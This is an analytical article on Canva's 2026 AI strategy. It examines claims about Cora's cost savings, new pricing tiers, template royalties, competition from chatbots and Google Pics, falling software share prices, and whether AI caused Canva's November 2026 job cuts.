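| August | Cost per task down nearly 90% | Canva AI 2.0 at its launch in April | Osmonbekov |
| December | Costs down at least 90% | Canva's costs before Cora | Kaye |
| December | 90% cheaper | Outside frontier models | 中财网 |
| December | Up to 95% cheaper and ten times as fast | The April product on the same tasks | Faisal |
| December | As little as a sixteenth of the cost | Leading frontier alternatives, in Canva's internal tests | Dotson |

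In August, two months before Canva released Craft and four months before it released Cora, Perkins reported a saving of nearly 90%. If a task cost $1 in April, it cost about 11 cents in August. In December it would have cost 10 cents or less by Obrecht's figure, and 5 cents by the most favourable one. The cost therefore fell by about 89 cents between April and August, and by at most about 6 cents more between August and December.

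The 90% saving is not good evidence that Cora itself was the breakthrough. Canva may already have been using early versions of its new models in August. It may also have made the April system more efficient, for example by sending simple requests to cheaper outside models. Perkins said only that the company had rebuilt the architecture and reduced the cost of each task.

Faisal gives figures for one component, Brush, a model that interprets pictures and text together. Canva says it is 69% faster and 46% cheaper per task, though Faisal does not specify the baseline. A 46% saving is far short of 90%, so the savings on other parts of the system must have been much larger.

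"Up to 95%" describes the best case, so it would be accurate even if one kind of task became 95% cheaper and all the others 60% cheaper. "At least 90%" is a stronger claim, but it is unclear whether Obrecht meant every task or the average. Canva has not published the dollar cost per task or the mix of tasks behind any of these percentages.

The ten-fold speed claim has similar gaps. It could refer to the wait for a first draft or the time needed to finish a whole campaign, which may have improved by very different amounts. A first draft that arrives ten times sooner saves little time if the user needs an hour to correct it. According to 中财网, Canva says users publish a larger share of the designs they make with its AI. This would be better evidence of quality if the company gave the figures.

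A low cost per task had already failed once to keep Canva's AI spending down. In April, Canva advertised image generation at a thirtieth of the price of frontier models, but within four months it cut its growth forecast because AI cost too much. Use had tripled, and much of the work still went to outside models.

The percentages also refer to the cost of delivering AI. They probably leave out researchers' salaries and the cost of training models that are never released, both of which Canva has to pay however cheap each task becomes. Canva could take years to recover what it spent developing I2V and Lucid Origin, even if they are cheap to run.

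### New prices for heavier users

Canva used part of the saving to give people more AI use and began charging the heaviest users extra. Obrecht told Gordon in December that Canva could be "very generous" with its free and ordinary paid plans, while adding higher-priced tiers for "AI-heavy users" and one-off credit packs from $10.

Users choose among three levels of Cora. Standard uses the least of their allowance, Ultra is the most powerful and uses the most, and Premium is in between. Medina found these terms on Canva's Mexican website on launch day. The dollar prices are conversions at that day's exchange rate.

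| Plan | Monthly price in Mexico | Levels of Cora | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | Standard and Premium | Limited |
| Pro | 150 pesos (about $7.50) | All three | Large |
| Business | 210 pesos a person (about $10.50) | All three | Larger, with top-ups |

Keeping Ultra from free users limits Canva's greatest risk, especially if Ultra uses outside models more than the other levels do. Canva has not confirmed that it does, but Dotson describes the top of the range as "advanced AI reasoning", the work Canva would find hardest to do with small models.

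Pro users can pay another $100 a month for an AI Pass, which lets them use AI more. That is about 13 times the monthly price of Pro in Mexico, so the pass is clearly for people who use AI for much of their working day. The prices and terms of the credit packs are less clear. Gordon gives a starting price of $10, while Medina cites a report of packs at $20, $50 and $100. Medina also found that the Mexican site sold credits only to Business customers, who had to use them within 30 days.

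Canva does not say how many designs each of these plans includes. David Mario Smith, an analyst at InFlow Analysis, wanted Canva to show the cost of a job before it starts, according to Medina. Without that, the taco restaurant's owner cannot know whether five Instagram posts will use a tenth of the month's allowance or all of it. Vague limits suit Canva because it can tighten them if costs rise again, but they make it harder for customers to judge whether $100 is a fair price.

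Limits also protect Canva from fraud. Song, citing Startup Daily, reports that fraudsters exploited the link between Canva and Leonardo accounts earlier in 2026 to obtain free AI credits and sell them. Unlike Canva's free templates, AI credits are worth stealing because each one buys computing that somebody else has paid for.

Canva gave investors some reason to think that AI users would pay. More than 80 million people used its AI, and they were ten times more likely than others to upgrade from the free plan, according to Faisal's summary of its announcement. But the AI may not have caused the upgrades, because people who are already keen on Canva are more likely both to try its AI and to subscribe. The figures also come from the pre-Cora tools, which Obrecht said had failed to convert enough free users.

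### Payments to the people who make templates

Cora brought back the templates Canva had been moving away from. *Canva is betting its future on an AI overhaul* (Tolomia, 2026) described Canva AI 2.0 in April as replacing the company's template-first approach with agents that build designs from a conversation. Eight months later, Canva was showing people templates before they had finished typing. Obrecht called Cora "the anti-slop machine", slop being the common word for low-quality material made with AI.

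Templates probably make Cora cheaper as well as better. If a human designer has already settled the layout, Cora only has to change the parts specific to the customer. The user is also less likely to ask for more versions, because the first one started from a template they liked.

Medina reports that Canva pays the designer when somebody uses a template through Cora and publishes the result. The money comes from a creator fund that Canva set up in 2023. Most accounts, including Canva's press release, put the fund at $200 million, but Medina noticed that Canva's page about Cora listed it as $250 million. Canva may have enlarged the fund and updated only that page.

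The fund already paid royalties to designers who agreed to let Canva train AI on their work, according to The Letter Two in 2025. A designer could now be paid both for helping to train a model and for providing the starting point for a design the model then alters. Accounts of Craft do not make clear whether all the designers of its millions of templates had agreed to this and received royalties.

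The total size of the fund is a poor guide to what one designer will earn, and Canva has not published the royalty rate. A designer whose template 10,000 people used would make $100 at one cent for each published design, or $1,000 at ten cents. The royalty is also another cost for Canva that rises with use. If an AI task now costs a fraction of a cent, even a one-cent royalty would cost more than the AI itself.

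### The researchers and the restructure

Canva released Craft 13 days before it announced the restructure and Cora 34 days after. The rebuild took eight months, and the merged Product Org had existed for only about five weeks when Cora came out, so the old organisation did most of the work on Cora. Canva may still have been poorly organised, since a few good teams can succeed inside a company that is too complicated.

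Obrecht told Gordon in December that Canva had made the cuts in response to sprawl, not AI, and wanted to return to the "small, empowered teams" it had before COVID. Perkins had already asked for broader roles and more product teams in Sydney. Neither named specific AI skills that Canva lacked or said it would replace departing staff with AI specialists.

Public reports do not show whether Canva hired anyone for AI work during the cuts. Canva also did not break down the 1,271 affected roles by team, so the cuts may have included AI researchers. Canva does seem to have valued this group. Fiasson was running generative AI for the whole company in October, and Leonardo researchers had helped to build Craft, three months after The Australian reported that Canva had sidelined their unit.

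Canva had also acquired AI staff by buying companies. In April, Gordon reported that Canva had just bought Simtheory, which made a platform for building AI agents, and Ortto, a marketing automation business. Such purchases bring in teams that already work together, and these staff would not appear in a count of job advertisements.

The research division was small compared with the restructure, with about 120 people, or about 2% of Canva's workforce. Using invented salaries of $400,000 a year for each person in the division and $100,000 for each job cut, Canva would need to cut 480 jobs to cover the division's $48 million cost. That number of redundancies would fit what Perkins announced. Canva could therefore have covered its AI researchers' pay with the money it saved on other staff, but it has not said that it did.

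## Why the creative industry took the cuts as a warning

On the day Canva announced the restructure, Joe Foley argued in Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* that AI was now hurting the companies that had helped to spread it. Foley wrote that designers and illustrators, the website's audience, had watched more and more businesses settle for AI "slop" in their branding, and that many of these workers blamed Canva and Adobe.

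### Foley's argument

Foley's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Canva and Adobe helped make AI image generation commonplace by building it into their software.
2. People can increasingly use AI to make designs, and even design software, without either company.
3. Canva and Adobe are therefore adding AI to survive, more than to grow or innovate.
4. They may still lose.

Foley concludes that the layoffs are a warning for creative software in general, citing Perkins's admission that growth had slowed, the fall in Adobe's share price, and a free AI-written alternative to Adobe's programs that "works to an extent".

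Hinchliffe describes two ways in which AI hurt Canva, a "double-whammy" that the article does not separate. AI features are expensive to provide, and people can use other AI tools to make pictures they once made in Canva. Canva says it has built cheaper models, which can reduce the expense but won't bring back people who now make party invitations in ChatGPT.

Most of the evidence about Canva's bad year concerns costs. There is less evidence that users left for other AI tools, and it comes largely from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information and from Kaye's report that poor quality drove some customers to rivals.

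The claim that Canva added AI to survive is only partly right. Obrecht's warning in April that Canva had to disrupt itself or be disrupted supports it. But Canva already had generative AI in its product by early 2023, when it was growing fast. Clune cited research by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that customer spending on AI was growing faster at Canva than at other leading software companies. Obrecht told Gordon in December that "you're happy to trade off margin for growth", which is an ordinary reason for an ambitious company to spend money.

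Foley also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic would ever make a profit, because Chinese companies offer similar technology for less. This competition would lower the price Canva pays for AI models, but it would also make chatbots cheaper for Canva's customers.

### Asking a chatbot for the finished design

Suppose a florist wants an Instagram picture announcing late opening hours before Mother's Day. A few years ago the florist might have opened Canva, picked a template and typed in the hours. Now the florist can describe the picture to ChatGPT and post the result. If it's good enough, opening Canva isn't worth the trouble, even if Canva's version would look better.

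Canva loses little on the day this happens, because the florist was probably a free user, and it may even save the cost of an AI request. The damage comes later, because many of Canva's subscribers start as free users and this one may never come back.

Chatbots are weaker at revising a design. ChatGPT usually returns a flat picture, so a florist who changes the closing time has to ask for a new one. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, can lay out a web page or a simple graphic by writing code. The words remain editable text, but someone who can't read code has to ask Claude for each change.

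Google has gone further towards a direct replacement for Canva. It announced an app called Google Pics in May 2026 and released it widely on 1 September, according to Simons's *Google Pics is a Canva rival, and it's now available for all* (2026). Users can start a design from scratch or edit an existing picture. The app identifies separate objects in a picture so users can move or resize them individually. It can also change or translate the words in a picture while keeping the font, and several people can edit at once.

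Pics is available only with certain paid plans, including Google's AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions and several versions of Workspace, its office software. That helps Canva keep the users who pay nothing, but its sales to businesses are at greater risk. A company that already pays for one of these Workspace plans gets Pics with it and can open it inside Google Docs and Slides, so its finance department may well ask why the company needs Canva too.

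All three AI companies are also Canva's partners. Simons notes that people can use Canva in Google's Gemini chatbot and in Google Search's AI Mode. Anthropic connected Claude to Canva in July 2025, and three months later OpenAI made Canva one of the first apps available inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has published an interview with Adams, who said that people with AI would do "way better" than people without it.

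These arrangements place Canva alongside the platform owner's own competing products. Someone who asks Gemini for a poster may end up in Canva without having thought of going there, but Google can decide how prominently Canva and its own tool, Pics, appear in Gemini.

So far, chatbots do not seem to have drawn most users away from Canva. Capital Brief's *As AI layoffs ravage tech, Cliff Obrecht explains what it takes* reports that Andreessen Horowitz ranked Canva third in web visits among generative AI products, behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The ranking probably overstates Canva's popularity as an AI product, because it may include people who visit the site only to use an ordinary template. It also doesn't measure how many designs people now make elsewhere.

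### Using AI to copy Adobe's programs

The Adobe alternative in Foley's article is almost certainly ArtCraft, which attracted wide attention in early October. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, reported that Brandon Thomas, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write free alternatives to seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and InDesign. Thomas was tired of Adobe's cancellation fees and wanted to free creative workers from what he considered predatory subscriptions.

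Foley calls the software "vibe-coded", a term for programs that people make by telling an AI what they want, often without reading much of the code. The title of TechSpot's report on Thomas's project, *Software is over*, is the boldest prediction about where this leads.

Ernie Smith, who had fallen out with Adobe over its prices and its neglect of some users, tried ArtCraft's programs for Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026). They were fast and took up tens of megabytes instead of hundreds, and Smith was editing an image within a couple of minutes. But the colour pickers and smaller menus were rough. The InDesign counterpart did not find Smith's fonts until it was updated, and it would not accept typed colour codes, though the Photoshop counterpart would. Smith could still imagine using the InDesign counterpart to make a small magazine or open old Adobe files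 without a subscription.

Those jobs are useful, but a studio with a client deadline needs more. Thomas had promoted the project on Reddit by projecting roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month, then told readers of the technology forum Hacker News that it was not "anywhere close to ready". According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the project's own roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work and full parity as an estimated another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours away.

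If an agent-hour means one AI agent working for an hour, ten agents running day and night could finish in 10 to 17 days. The one-month projection was therefore less absurd than it sounds if the roadmap had counted all the work, but it probably hadn't. Many faults in design software appear only when professionals use it on real jobs, for example when a printer rejects a file or a client's old document opens with the text in the wrong place. More agents do little to speed up this testing.

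ArtCraft is also different from the future Foley describes, in which people generate their own software. Thomas generated the programs once, and anyone can download them, just as they could already download free image editors such as GIMP. This is the more likely threat to Adobe, because most designers don't want to supervise an AI while it writes a replacement for Photoshop. They only need one person to do that well and keep fixing the program.

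Canva would be harder to replace in this way. Its customers use a large library of templates and pictures, as well as servers that let colleagues work on the same design. Claude can write an editor, but somebody would still have to license the pictures and pay for the servers. Most of Canva's users already pay nothing, so they would save no money by switching.

Canva has itself pushed down the price of professional design software. City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate* describes its purchase of Affinity, a British company whose programs designers had long seen as an alternative to Adobe's. Canva made Affinity permanently free in October 2025, according to Mediaweek's *Canva’s new AI suite sparks agency jitters*. Adobe therefore had a free rival backed by a large company a year before ArtCraft appeared, and that rival did not depend on anyone's ability to generate software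 with AI.

### How share prices fell while revenue rose

The Guardian's report on the restructure, as reposted by Slashdot, placed Canva among software companies "fighting to stay competitive against cheaper artificial intelligence disrupters". Investors shared that fear, and their sell-off of software shares became known as the "SaaS-pocalypse". Foley wrote in November that Adobe's shares had fallen by around 25% in a year and more than 60% in five years. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Figma's shares had lost almost 85% of their value since its stock market debut.

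Sales at these companies did not collapse. Adobe's revenue rose from $15.8 billion in its 2021 financial year to $23.8 billion in 2025, and the company then forecast about $26 billion for 2026. The periods in the table do not match exactly, but the figures show how far revenue and share prices had diverged.

| Company | Revenue growth | Share price or valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 11% in its 2025 financial year | Down about 25% in the year to November 2026 |
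| Figma | 48% in the second quarter of 2026 | Down almost 85% between its debut and April 2026 |
| Canva | 25% in the second quarter of 2026 | Down 17% to 35% since August 2025, depending on the valuer |

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can fall while the business is still growing. A simple way to value a share is to divide the cash the company is expected to earn per share next year by the return investors want minus the growth they expect. If a company is expected to earn $10 a share next year, investors want a 10% annual return, and they expect growth of 6% a year forever, a share is worth $10 divided by 0.04, or $250.

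A year later the business has done well, and investors expect it to earn $11 a share. But they have also seen what chatbots can do and now expect long-term growth of only 2%. The share is worth $11 divided by 0.08, or $137.50. It has lost 45% of its value even though expected earnings have risen by 10%.

Adobe's case is similar. Its revenue grew by about half in four years, while its share price fell by more than 60% in five, so investors were paying about a quarter as much for each dollar of its annual sales. AI does not explain all of that, because Adobe's shares had already lost roughly half their value by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as interest rates rose and technology shares fell generally. They recovered most of the loss by early 2024 and then fell again, and this later fall is better evidence for Foley's argument than the five-year figure.

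Much of the 85% fall in Figma's share price reversed a jump on the first day of trading. Investors in its 2025 share offering paid $33 a share, and the price closed at $115.50 that day. A fall of 85% from that close leaves a share worth about $17, roughly half the offer price, which is still a heavy loss for a company whose sales were growing by 48%.

Share prices also reflect what investors fear, and investors can be wrong. If Foley cites the fall in Adobe's shares as evidence that AI threatens the company, but the shares fell because investors think it does, the fall adds little to the argument, and a loss of customers would be stronger evidence.

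Even after the August cut, Canva expected revenue to grow by 20% in 2026, which would add more than $600 million to its 2025 sales. That forecast gives no indication that customers were leaving in large numbers, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was fighting desperately to survive.

Revenue can lag behind a loss of customers, though. An annual subscriber who switches to ChatGPT in May might not cancel Canva until the following January. The company's growth was already slowing, and some of its strongest competition, including Google Pics, arrived only in the second half of the year. The 20% forecast is good evidence that AI had not displaced Canva by 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

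### Designers who blame Canva

Some designers criticized Canva long before it had AI. In an interview summarized in Briefly's *'Creatives are going to be elevated'*, Obrecht recalled that when the company launched, many told it "we hate you" and accused it of ruining their industry. Canva responded by asking why difficult tools should define a professional's skill. He said designers came to see that Canva spared them dull tasks, such as updating business cards, and left them time for better work.

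Routine work is also a source of income for designers. Suppose a freelance designer earns $50,000 a year, $30,000 from business cards, menus and small corrections, and $20,000 from original branding. If clients start doing the routine jobs themselves, the designer has to sell two and a half times as much branding to earn the same. Some designers can do that, but a beginner with no reputation probably can't, and many beginners find their first clients through routine jobs.

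Nobody can easily count how much work Canva has taken from designers. Some people who use its templates would otherwise have hired a designer, but many would have made a worse design themselves in Word. Templates replace commissions even without AI, because thousands of customers use one designer's work. Generative AI extends this to jobs that no template suits, such as an illustration of a particular shop or character. This is one reason illustrators may have more to fear from generative AI than from the original Canva.

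Advertising and design agencies became nervous in October 2025, when Canva released AI tools for producing videos, emails and advertising. Responding for Canva, Segrist told Mediaweek that none of the tools worked without human imagination and that creativity "will be the edge". City AM reported that Canva's expansion, particularly into AI, had complicated its image as a people-first business, and that an earlier, smaller round of job cuts had prompted wider unease about AI's effect on creative work.

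The introduction to a podcast interview with Perkins, *Canva’s CEO on its big pivot to AI enterprise software*, linked the public's dislike of AI to fears about lost jobs and slop, which it said came together in "creative software that doesn't require creatives anymore".

In Tedium, Smith directed much of the blame at Adobe for adding AI features that many creative workers had said they did not want. He attributed this partly to stock market pressure. He still welcomed ArtCraft, which he described as "fighting AI slop with AI slop", because he thought human-led open-source projects could learn from it. People who dislike AI images may be happy to use AI-written software, especially if it saves them paying for a subscription.

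### Whether human-made design will become more valuable

Segrist's remark about creativity contains a more hopeful prediction. If anyone can make an acceptable poster in seconds, acceptable posters will stop attracting attention, and businesses that want to stand out may pay more for a designer with ideas. Obrecht made a similar bet in December when he promoted Cora's human-made templates as an answer to slop.

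Both of them were selling Canva's products, so their optimism is weak evidence. In a Canva survey that Adams cited in his interview with OpenAI, 82% of marketing leaders said AI freed them for more exciting and creative work. That is also weak evidence, because marketing leaders commission designs. They may find their work more exciting when they no longer have to wait for an outside designer, even if that designer has lost a client.

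The prediction could still come true for some people. A restaurant chain spending millions on a new brand has good reason to hire a designer with a distinctive style, but a restaurant owner who needs a flyer by Tuesday usually doesn't. Demand for distinctive work could therefore rise while the total number of paid design jobs falls.

Template makers could earn more royalties if customers use Cora more. But customers tend to choose from a small number of popular designs, so most of the extra money could go to a few template makers. Illustrators who work on commission would get nothing from this system.

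### Canva's answer to the chatbots

Canva's executives say that AI and editing tools belong in the same product. Obrecht told Gordon that people had been using AI for "one-shot outputs, or prompting and re-prompting to get an asset". He said "the real prize" was combining the AI labs' models with an application in which people can finish the work. On this view, Canva can add powerful models to an editor that hundreds of millions of people already know, while the labs are adding basic editing to their models.

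If a chatbot returns a flat picture, a florist who needs to change the closing time on it is better off in Canva. Canva can therefore work with OpenAI and Anthropic without simply helping its competitors, because people can start in a chatbot and move to Canva when they want control.

The combination Obrecht describes is a poor answer to Google, which has its own AI models, a widely used office suite and now an image editor that works inside it. Google can offer the same combination without paying an outside lab for the most difficult requests, whereas Canva still pays one. Canva has real advantages in its templates, its free edition and its users' habits, but Google has time to work on all three.

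Creative Bloq returned to the subject on 8 December, when John (2026), in *Canva unveils 'breakthrough' new AI assistant*, asked whether Cora could turn the company around after a "profoundly difficult" year. That depends on how many people start paying for Canva because of Cora, which nobody could know on launch day.

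## Whether AI caused the job cuts

By December 2026, Canva's executives and the journalists covering the restructure had offered five explanations for it between them. Four involve AI. AI might be doing the work of the people who lost their jobs, Canva's AI bills might have left less money for salaries, rival AI tools might have slowed its growth, or Canva might have needed different people to build AI products. The fifth is that Canva had built up too many teams and layers of management.

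Several of these explanations could be true at once, since a company whose growth slows will examine its management layers more closely. But they imply different things about who would lose their jobs and what Canva would do afterwards.

### What Perkins and Obrecht said

Perkins blamed the layoffs on slower growth and an organisation that had become too complicated. She mentioned "new technology" when writing about Canva's customers, and did not write that it let Canva manage with fewer people. Her remark supports the idea that AI had changed Canva's market, but not that it had taken over employees' work.

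Five weeks later, Obrecht attributed the changes to sprawl rather than AI, according to Gordon's paraphrase. On this point, Gordon directly quotes only the words "small, empowered teams", which Perkins had used in her note. Obrecht was repeating the company's explanation, so his account doesn't independently confirm hers.

Perkins said Canva had to change because growth had slowed, and Obrecht told Kaye that the problems with Canva AI 2.0 had set growth back by about six months. If both are right, AI contributed to the redundancies even if AI has not taken over any dismissed employee's job. Obrecht may have been denying only that AI had replaced staff, in which case he did not contradict himself.

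Both executives had reasons to play AI down. Canva sells AI tools to people who worry that AI will take their work, and it needs its employees to keep using those tools. Saying that AI had replaced several hundred colleagues would have upset both groups. Blaming AI bills would have worried investors just as Obrecht was trying to restore the growth Canva needed for a stock market listing. Sprawl was safer to blame because a restructure could plausibly fix it.

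Blaming the organisation was also embarrassing for Perkins and Obrecht, who had built it and run it throughout its expansion. If they had only wanted to impress investors, they could have boasted that AI had made the company more efficient, as other executives did that year. They didn't, which is mild evidence that they didn't see AI as a replacement for the people leaving. They may also have expected the claim to upset designers more than it pleased investors.

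Canva's earlier assurances are a reason not to give the denial much weight. A spokesperson told Capital Brief earlier in 2026 that the company had no plans for layoffs, and in a previous year Canva had told staff that using more AI would not lead to job losses.

### How journalists connected AI to the cuts

Many news reports linked the restructure to AI, but in different ways. The most direct headline was The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems*. The table compares it with four other accounts.

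| Account | Connection with AI |
|---|---|
| ABC, as cited by Xinhua | The restructure would prepare Canva to build AI products |
| The Guardian | Canva was competing with cheaper AI companies |
| The Information | The layoffs followed problems with Canva's AI rollout |
| Hinchliffe, in Fortune | AI features were expensive, and users could turn to other AI tools |
| The Straits Times | AI let people manage without specialist programs and companies manage with fewer workers |

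The ABC's account describes what Canva would do after the restructure. It could be correct even if AI caused none of the redundancies, since a company can reorganise because growth is slow and then use the new structure to build AI products.

The trouble with Canva AI 2.0 became public in August and the layoffs came in November, so "after" in The Information's headline is accurate. But many other things happened to software companies in those three months, and the order of events alone doesn't show that the trouble caused the layoffs.

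The Straits Times, in a report from the news agency Bloomberg, came closest to suggesting that AI was replacing employees. It described Canva's changes as part of a wider upheaval in which "companies are using AI to operate with fewer workers". That may be true of the industry, but the report gave no example from Canva.

News organisations have an incentive to emphasise AI, because a story about AI destroying jobs usually attracts more readers than one about a company merging its Product, Growth and Platform teams. The reports may still be right, but a headline that mentions AI is weak evidence of what Canva's managers discussed.

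### Whether AI took over the work of dismissed staff

If AI replaced people, the redundancies should be concentrated in work that AI does well, such as documentation, customer support and routine programming. Canva should be able to produce as much as before without hiring replacements. Its managers would probably have tested AI on those tasks before cutting the jobs.

Without a breakdown of the affected roles, nobody outside Canva can make the most useful comparison, between the jobs cut and the work AI can do. Canva said it wanted some people to move to Sydney and most hybrid staff to spend more time together in offices, changes that fit poorly with replacement by AI. The reported cuts in Prague covered nearly the whole office, regardless of the work people did there.

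The merging of specialist jobs fits better. An AI assistant makes it easier for a programmer to work in an unfamiliar part of a product, because it can explain the existing code and write a first version. Suppose a team once needed one specialist in animation and another in exporting files. With AI, one of them might cover both jobs. Canva could then cut the other job even though AI could do neither alone. Information Age's unsourced report that AI was changing the skills Canva needed is consistent with this, but it did not identify particular jobs.

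When Obrecht compared Anthropic's headcount with its rapid releases in his deleted Slack message, he was at least thinking about how much a smaller workforce could produce. But the comparison was a poor guide to how many people Canva needed. An AI laboratory's releases can range from a new model to a small change in an app, and Anthropic has no template library to maintain for more than 250 million monthly users. Even if all 1,271 affected people had left, Canva would have had about 4,500 employees, nearly twice the figure in Obrecht's message.

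### The technical writers

The evidence that AI replaced staff at Canva is much stronger for 2025. In late March that year, Canva dismissed ten of its 12 technical writers, who wrote internal and external guides and manuals. The founders had told employees at a meeting in mid-2024 to use AI wherever possible. Writers who spoke anonymously to the Australian Financial Review said they had followed that instruction, according to Startup Daily.

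Canva said engineers would take more responsibility for documentation while "incorporating new tools to support this process". It did not tell staff that the redundancies were a result of AI. Startup Daily asked whether the new tools used AI models. City AM later reported that they did, and that AI would help developers write and maintain the documents themselves.

Duncan Clark, who ran Canva's European business, denied to City AM that AI was replacing people and described the change as "rethinking how work gets done". But if an engineer using AI produces the manuals a technical writer used to produce, the writer has still lost the job because of AI. Canva also asked employees to show in their performance reviews how they used AI, and some staff did not believe the redundancies were unrelated to AI, as Startup Daily reported later in 2025.

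The writers' case meets most of the tests for replacement by AI. Their work was mostly text, which language models produce well. Managers had pushed AI before the cut, and afterward they described a new way of doing the same work. But nobody has published a comparison of the quality of Canva's documentation before and after the cut, and engineers with deadlines may have stopped writing some of it.

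Canva had also cut jobs before November 2026. Nineteen months earlier, ChannelNews called the dismissal of the writers Canva's "first known round of redundancies". This contradicts The Information's claim that the November round was the company's first, which Human Resources Director repeated as the "first redundancy round" in Canva's 13-year history. Canva also reportedly cut its finance team before November, for reasons that are not public.

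The earlier cuts affected ten people, about 0.2% of a workforce of more than 5,000. November 2026 was therefore the first mass layoff, which may be all reporters meant. But the looser wording leaves out the one group of Canva employees whose job losses can most strongly be attributed to AI. It also makes it easier to think that Canva had not replaced people's work with AI before the restructure.

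Canva's replacement of a small number of technical writers does not show that the larger cuts of November 2026 had the same cause. Canva chose the writers by occupation, but in November it described changes to layers, locations and teams. A manager who lost a job because Canva merged two departments was in a very different position from a technical writer.

### Whether AI bills left less money for salaries

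The Information's headline could mean that Canva cut jobs to pay for AI. If so, the savings should cover a significant part of its AI bills, and Canva should have been less inclined to cut jobs once its AI became cheaper.

Perkins said in August that the cost of an AI task had already fallen by nearly 90%, three months before she announced the job cuts. By the time of the announcement, Canva had also paused the rollout and released Craft. These measures directly addressed the AI bill by reducing either the number of requests or the cost of each one.

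Layoffs could not have saved enough to cover AI costs on the scale Canva feared. In Obrecht's hypothetical example, AI use by all of Canva's monthly users would cost $250 million a month, or $3 billion a year. If Canva's 5,780 employees earned an average of $100,000 (an invented figure), their combined salaries would be $578 million a year, less than a fifth of that cost.

Canva never paid such a bill because it held the features back, so it is fairer to compare the savings from the layoffs with the missing revenue. Canva lowered its growth forecast, which cut its expected 2026 sales by roughly $300 million. At the same hypothetical salary, 320 to 950 redundancies would save $32 million to $95 million a year, about a tenth to a third of that amount. The six months' pay for departing staff would also use up the first six months of savings.

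The savings would matter more over several years, because Canva would avoid those salaries every year after the first. It could spend the money on chips or researchers, or report it as profit, which would help it sell shares to the public. Executives who expected AI to remain a large expense might therefore have wanted a smaller payroll even after the emergency had passed.

Obrecht told Gordon that Canva would have accepted higher AI costs for a better product, which makes those costs less likely to be the main reason for the cuts. His remark suggests that poor sales mattered more than the size of the AI bill. The best evidence for a direct link would be a forecast or board paper showing how much Canva planned to save on salaries and where it planned to spend the money. Canva has published neither.

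### Whether AI rivals slowed Canva's growth

Hinchliffe named competition from other AI tools as one of two ways AI had hurt Canva. Information Age similarly wrote that free AI tools let people finish projects that once required dedicated software. Perkins's sentence about customers' changing expectations fits this explanation better than it fits the others.

If rivals were taking Canva's customers, Canva should see the most cancellations or the sharpest drop in new users among people who use it for tasks that chatbots do well, such as making a single social media picture. Companies that share designs among many employees should be slower to leave. A cheaper AI system would not by itself bring back the customers Canva lost.

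There is little public evidence that users turned to ChatGPT. Canva's growth slowed, but the company has not published figures on cancellations or on what people used before they left. The halted rollout also slowed growth and can account for part of the shortfall. If growth recovers quickly once everyone has Cora, the rollout was probably the larger problem, but competition becomes the more convincing explanation if users stay away from a product that is better and cheaper to run.

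Slower growth, whatever its cause, can explain why Canva needed fewer people. If Canva had hired for 30% revenue growth and then lowered its forecast to 20%, it would expect $120 instead of $130 for every $100 of the previous year's sales, or about 7.7% less than planned. If its staffing needs were proportional to revenue, it would have about 445 too many people out of 5,780.

That number falls inside the range of 320 to 950 redundancies, so slower growth could account for a cut of roughly the right size. The calculation is crude because a company does not need 20% more accountants or server engineers to sell 20% more subscriptions. Canva may also have hired more cautiously than its forecast implied. Even so, explaining the number of people who left does not require assuming a large productivity gain from AI.

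Slower growth is a poor explanation for the rest of the plan. A company with 445 surplus employees can reduce hiring or make small cuts across all its offices without merging its product teams or making Sydney their main base.

### Whether Canva wanted people with different skills

The ABC gives one version of this explanation. Perkins's phrase "the right mix of skills and experience" could be read the same way.

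A company replacing one set of skills with another can be expected to keep its existing AI specialists and start hiring soon after the layoffs. If Canva made 600 people redundant and then hired 400 AI engineers, for example, its workforce would fall by only 200, and the main change would be in its employees' skills.

A University of Sydney (2026) article about layoffs at Meta and Microsoft proposed a similar test. The companies' claims that AI is useful will look stronger if they hire people with different skills, redesign their work and become more capable, but sceptics will have a better case if the companies only keep the money they save on salaries.

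In December it was still too early to apply this test to Canva. Only five weeks had passed since the announcement, and many departing employees in countries with long notice periods were still on the payroll. There was no public evidence of large-scale AI hiring, although Canva had bought AI companies earlier in the year. Its job advertisements and total headcount over the following year will be more useful than its executives' statements at the time.

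Canva's existing staff had also just shown that they could build AI products. The research division finished Craft before the restructure, and most of the work on Cora took place under the old structure. Canva may have needed more people who could build such products, or needed the rest of the company to work differently around them, but neither explains why it could not retrain more of the people it dismissed, as its Pathways team had once done on a small scale.

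The phrase about the right mix of skills is too broad to show much about whether AI caused the cuts. It could describe replacing designers with machine-learning researchers, but also replacing managers with programmers, or narrow specialists with people who can do several jobs. Perkins wrote it in the same sentence as "simplifying layers" and "consolidating overlapping responsibilities", which suggests she was thinking at least partly about ordinary organisational problems.

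### Whether the company had too many teams and layers

Perkins and Obrecht both attributed the cuts to sprawl, and this explanation accounts for more details of the plan than any other. Canva announced that it would merge departments, remove managers and bring scattered teams together, as one would expect if sprawl was the problem. Perkins also told staff that Canva had tried "many ways" to reduce complexity in recent years, so the problem began before the disappointing summer of 2026.

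Canva's description of the plan is not independent evidence of its reasons, though. A company that wanted to cut payroll for another reason would probably also merge teams and remove managers, because those are common ways to cut jobs. Better evidence would be a breakdown showing that managers and people with overlapping duties made up an unusually large share of the redundancies.

The headcount figures give only limited support to the explanation that Canva had overhired. Canva had more than 5,000 employees in April 2025, according to Startup Daily, and about 5,780 in November 2026, so its workforce grew by at most 16% in 19 months. Its quarterly revenue grew by 25% in a single year, so staff numbers were not growing faster than sales just before the cuts.

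A company can become harder to run even when its workforce grows more slowly than its revenue. A group of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 20 contains 190. Companies create departments and managers to make most of those conversations unnecessary, but the departments then have to coordinate with one another. Canva's three product teams and its offices in many time zones would have made that coordination harder.

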